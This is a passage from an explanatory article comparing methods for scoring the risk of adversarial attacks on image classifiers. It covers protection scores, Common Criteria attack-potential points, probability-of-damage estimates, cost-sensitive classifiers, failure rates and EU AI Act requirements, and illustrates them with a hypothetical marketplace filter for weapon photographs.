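The score depends heavily on which measures the assessor includes. Breier and colleagues let assessors leave out measures that don't apply, if they document why. If the marketplace left adversarial training out of the assessment, the other two weights would rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Its score would then be 0.66, almost the same as if it had introduced adversarial training.

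The method also recommends how much to spend. It assumes that a measure with implementation score S costs

cost = maximum cost × ((2S − 1)³ + 1) / 2

and looks for the scores that give the lowest cost per unit of protection. In the paper's own example, with three measures and four assets, the answer is 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. The assumed cost curve largely determines this. With only one measure, the cost per unit of protection is proportional to u² − u + 1, where u = 2S − 1, and this is always lowest at S = 0.75. The formula would recommend 0.75 for a cheap measure and an expensive one, whatever the asset is worth.

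Nobody has to run an attack to calculate any of these scores. They help a company find measures it has forgotten, but a protection score of 0.68 doesn't mean 68% of attacks would fail.

### Scoring the attacker

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smartcards, offer a way to add up different kinds of effort. Evaluators turn each kind into points with a fixed table. These are the points in version 3.1 of the scheme's evaluation manual:

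| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | From 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the target | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, made to order 7, several kinds made to order 9 |

A total below 10 means an attacker with "basic" attack potential can succeed. The next levels are enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19), high (20 to 24) and beyond high (25 or more).

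Suppose that a proficient person needs two weeks to get weapon photographs past the marketplace's filter, using public information and an ordinary computer. The total is 5 points, 2 for the two weeks and 3 for proficiency. If adversarial training makes the attack take an expert a month, the total is 10, with 4 points for the month and 6 for expertise, and the rating rises from basic to enhanced-basic. If the attacker also needs a confidential copy of the model, which might count as sensitive knowledge, another 7 points bring the total to 17. A white-box test leaves out those 7 points because the attacker is given the model.

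The scale would also have shown the gap in the street-sign study. A proficient attacker who finishes within a day, with standard equipment and public knowledge, gets 3 points. Access to half the training data would add 10 more if evaluators rated it as difficult. Schröder and Breier cite the smartcard version of this scale when they introduce their steps, but they don't use its points. In that version, finding an attack and repeating it get separate scores, which is useful when one specialist's work becomes a program anyone can download.

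The points are conventions, and no experiment shows that needing several experts should add exactly one point more than needing two months. The expertise ratings can also go out of date quickly if AI agents take over the design of attacks. The total describes only effort, so an attack that lets one weapon photograph through could get the same rating as one that disables the whole filter.

### Estimating the probability of damage

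Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, start from the usual definition of risk:

risk = probability of damage × cost of the damage

One approach defines the probability of damage as the chance that an attack fools the model and goes undetected. To estimate it, an evaluator runs a set of attacks on each test image and keeps the smallest change that fools the model. Showing altered images to people or to an automatic detector provides an estimate of the probability that a change of a given size goes unnoticed. The evaluator then averages the probabilities for the smallest successful changes over all the test images, using 0 for each image on which every attack failed.

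For the marketplace, suppose an evaluator tests five weapon photographs and finds the changes below, in brightness levels. The chance of escaping notice is in brackets.

| Photograph | Now | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (1.0) | 4 (0.8) |
| 2 | 2 (0.9) | 8 (0.5) |
| 3 | 2 (0.9) | 10 (0.3) |
| 4 | 4 (0.8) | 16 (0.1) |
| 5 | 6 (0.6) | None found (0) |
| Probability of damage | 0.84 | 0.34 |

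If each weapon photograph that gets through costs the company $500, the expected damage per attempt falls from $420 to $170. Once the company has estimated how many attempts to expect, it can compare this reduction with the price of adversarial training. It can't make that comparison with the protection score or the attack-potential points.

The method also avoids a fixed perturbation budget. Testing with a conventional budget of 8 levels amounts to assuming that nobody notices a change of 8 levels and everybody notices a change of 9. This method instead lowers the weight gradually as the perturbation grows, so the estimate uses the whole robustness–perturbation curve.

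However, the attacker's effort has no term of its own. The evaluator instead chooses attacks that match the attacker's resources, so the estimate applies to someone who has already decided to use them. A probability of 0.84 is therefore conditional on an attack, and isn't the company's chance of being attacked this year. The estimate is also too low if the evaluator chooses weak attacks. The method assumes that the size of a change determines how noticeable it is, which is only roughly true.

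### A probability without a detector

Klemenc and Trittenbach compared four CIFAR-10 models on 200 images, using two versions of projected gradient descent and DeepFool with eight budgets each.

| Model | Misclassified at 2/255 | Misclassified at 8/255 | Estimated probability of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained for robustness | 70% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Engstrom-Robust | 16% | 48% | 0.44 |
| Rice-Overfit | 20% | 42% | 0.43 |
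| Carmon-Semi | 13% | 33% | 0.33 |

The second and third models swap ranks depending on the budget, which the researchers present as a reason to use their estimate instead. But 0.44 and 0.43 are too close to separate with 200 images, so the estimate doesn't show which model is better.

These values aren't probabilities of real damage either, because no person or detector looked at the pictures. The researchers assumed that a detector is about as sensitive to changes as the four models are on average, which in effect compares each model's smallest changes with those of the whole group. The group's average must therefore be close to 0.5 however robust or fragile the models are, and the four values do average 0.49. Klemenc and Trittenbach offer this version only for relative comparisons, and its results aren't suitable for multiplying by a sum of money.

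### When some errors cost more than others

Klemenc and Trittenbach treat the cost of damage as a constant. Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, studied what happens when it isn't. They worked at RAND, an American research institute, and used ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They picked 100 at random as "sensitive" and gave each kind of error a cost:

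| Error | Cost |
|---|---|
| One insensitive class mistaken for another | 1 |
| One sensitive class mistaken for another | 2 |
| Insensitive class mistaken for a sensitive one | 5 |
| Sensitive class mistaken for an insensitive one | 200 |

A cost-sensitive classifier picks the label with the lowest expected cost instead of the most likely label. If the marketplace's filter used the last two costs, it would accept a photograph as harmless only if the probability that the photograph was harmless was above 200/205, or 97.6%.

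The researchers attacked an adversarially trained network on 50,000 images, using ten steps of projected gradient descent and an L∞ budget of 16 levels. Two attacks aimed for a particular wrong label, while a third, maxi-min, pushed the model's probabilities towards a point where every possible answer has a high expected loss.

| Attack | Accuracy, likeliest label | Average cost | Accuracy, lowest-cost label | Average cost |
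|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 6.47 | 61.2% | 2.38 |
| Random wrong label | 57.0% | 8.44 | 41.4% | 2.94 |
| Costly wrong label | 56.9% | 8.45 | 41.0% | 2.98 |
| Maxi-min | 60.1% | 13.94 | 49.2% | 3.50 |

When the classifier picked the most likely label, the maxi-min attack did 65% more harm than the random-label attack but left accuracy three points higher. Ranking the attacks by accuracy would therefore have made the most harmful one look the weakest. The harm figures imply that the maxi-min attack made the model mistake 61% to 68% of the sensitive pictures for insensitive ones, compared with 32% to 40% under the random-label attack.

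Accuracy is just as misleading for judging the defence. Under the maxi-min attack, picking the lowest-cost label cut the average cost by three quarters but reduced accuracy from 60.1% to 49.2%, so someone who compared only robust accuracy would have rejected the safer classifier.

The size of these effects depends on the cost table, which Hartnett and colleagues chose largely arbitrarily. They expect people to struggle to say whether missing a malignant tumour is 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The ranking of the attacks also depends on how much computation they use. With up to 1,000 steps, the maxi-min attack was still far more harmful than the others to the ordinary classifier, but its relative performance against the cost-sensitive classifier declined.

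The study also reduces its results to a single figure by treating the contest as a game. The attacker picks one of six attacks to raise the average cost, and the defender picks one of four ways of predicting to lower it. The figure is 3.39, the average cost when neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. It measures the damage when both sides make their best choices, but the game treats all six attacks as requiring equal effort.

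### Failures per second

Engineers who build brakes or aircraft controls often express reliability as a rate of dangerous failures over time. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, includes a study with Löfstedt and Elmroth that applies this idea to image classifiers. It calculates

failure rate = misclassified images / seconds needed to classify all the images

The researchers trained models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a range of defences, such as adding noise to the images or rounding the outputs. They ran eight kinds of evasion attack on 100 images from each dataset, for ten iterations each. They varied the settings of both attacks and defences to get hundreds of combinations.

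No defence helped against every attack, and the defences reduced accuracy on clean images. Under attack, the failure rate was roughly 0.1 per second on MNIST and 100 per second on CIFAR-10. Where lives are at risk, the study uses a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per second, taken from ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. The CIFAR-10 failure rate was about 100 billion times that limit.

These models clearly fall short of such a limit, but the factor by which they miss it means little. The failure rate under attack applies only if every picture is adversarial, whereas a limit for a car covers its normal operation. The rate also depends on speed. A model that gets 1% of its pictures wrong fails ten times a second if it classifies 1,000 pictures a second, but 0.1 times a second on a slower computer that classifies ten. The researchers acknowledge that faster hardware makes the rate worse, and that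 the defences improved it mostly by slowing the model down.

The study's lower estimate seems to use a different basis. It puts the failure rate without an attack at about 10⁻⁴ per second, citing 99.83% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. But a model that fails 100 times a second must classify at least 100 pictures a second, and at that speed an error rate of 0.17% already gives 0.17 failures a second.

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per second may also have the wrong unit, because IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, sets its limits per hour. Its strictest level for continuous operation allows fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, while 10⁻⁹ per second is 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, at least 360 times as many. These targets apply to random hardware faults. For software, the standard mostly prescribes development and testing methods, so it sets no failure rate for an image classifier.

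The same study compares the attacker's computation with the defender's. Producing one adversarial example took between a few milliseconds and ten seconds, with an average of about half a second, and the researchers conclude that attacks overwhelmingly need less computation than building the model. That conclusion is reasonable for a single image, but the owner trains the model once, while the attacker usually has to repeat the computation for each image. If training takes an hour, an attacker who needs half a second per image will have used as much computing time as the owner after 7,200 images. Adversarial patches are an exception, because the same pattern works on many images.

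Later in the thesis, Meyers reports that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, meaning that the computation grows only in proportion to the size of the task. He proposes the Training Rate and Survival Heuristic, a measure for rejecting vulnerable designs early, and extends it to account for money. He concludes that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without reducing accuracy.

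### What standards and regulators ask for

In January 2023, Klemenc and Trittenbach reviewed the draft of the European Union's AI Act and several safety standards for autonomous vehicles, including ISO 21448 and UL 4600. They found that these texts require an assessment of the risk from adversarial attacks, but that neither the texts nor the research literature adequately explained how to carry one out.

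The AI Act as adopted in 2024 is more specific about threats but not about measurement. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. It sets no perturbation budget, attack success rate or failure rate. Instead, it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

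ISO/IEC 27004 leaves the same choice open. It describes how to derive an indicator from attributes, but Schröder and Breier had to choose the attributes and formulas for attacks on neural networks. Although they followed the standard, they got an impossible damage score, and their account of effort left out access to the training data.

A developer can therefore use any of the figures described here to meet a general duty to assess the risk. For the marketplace, adversarial training raised the protection score from 0.38 to 0.68, raised the attack-potential rating from 5 points to 10, and lowered the probability of damage from 0.84 to 0.34. All three figures improved, but they measure different things, and no formula converts one into another. Two companies could each honestly report a risk figure for the same filter, and a customer might have no way to compare them.
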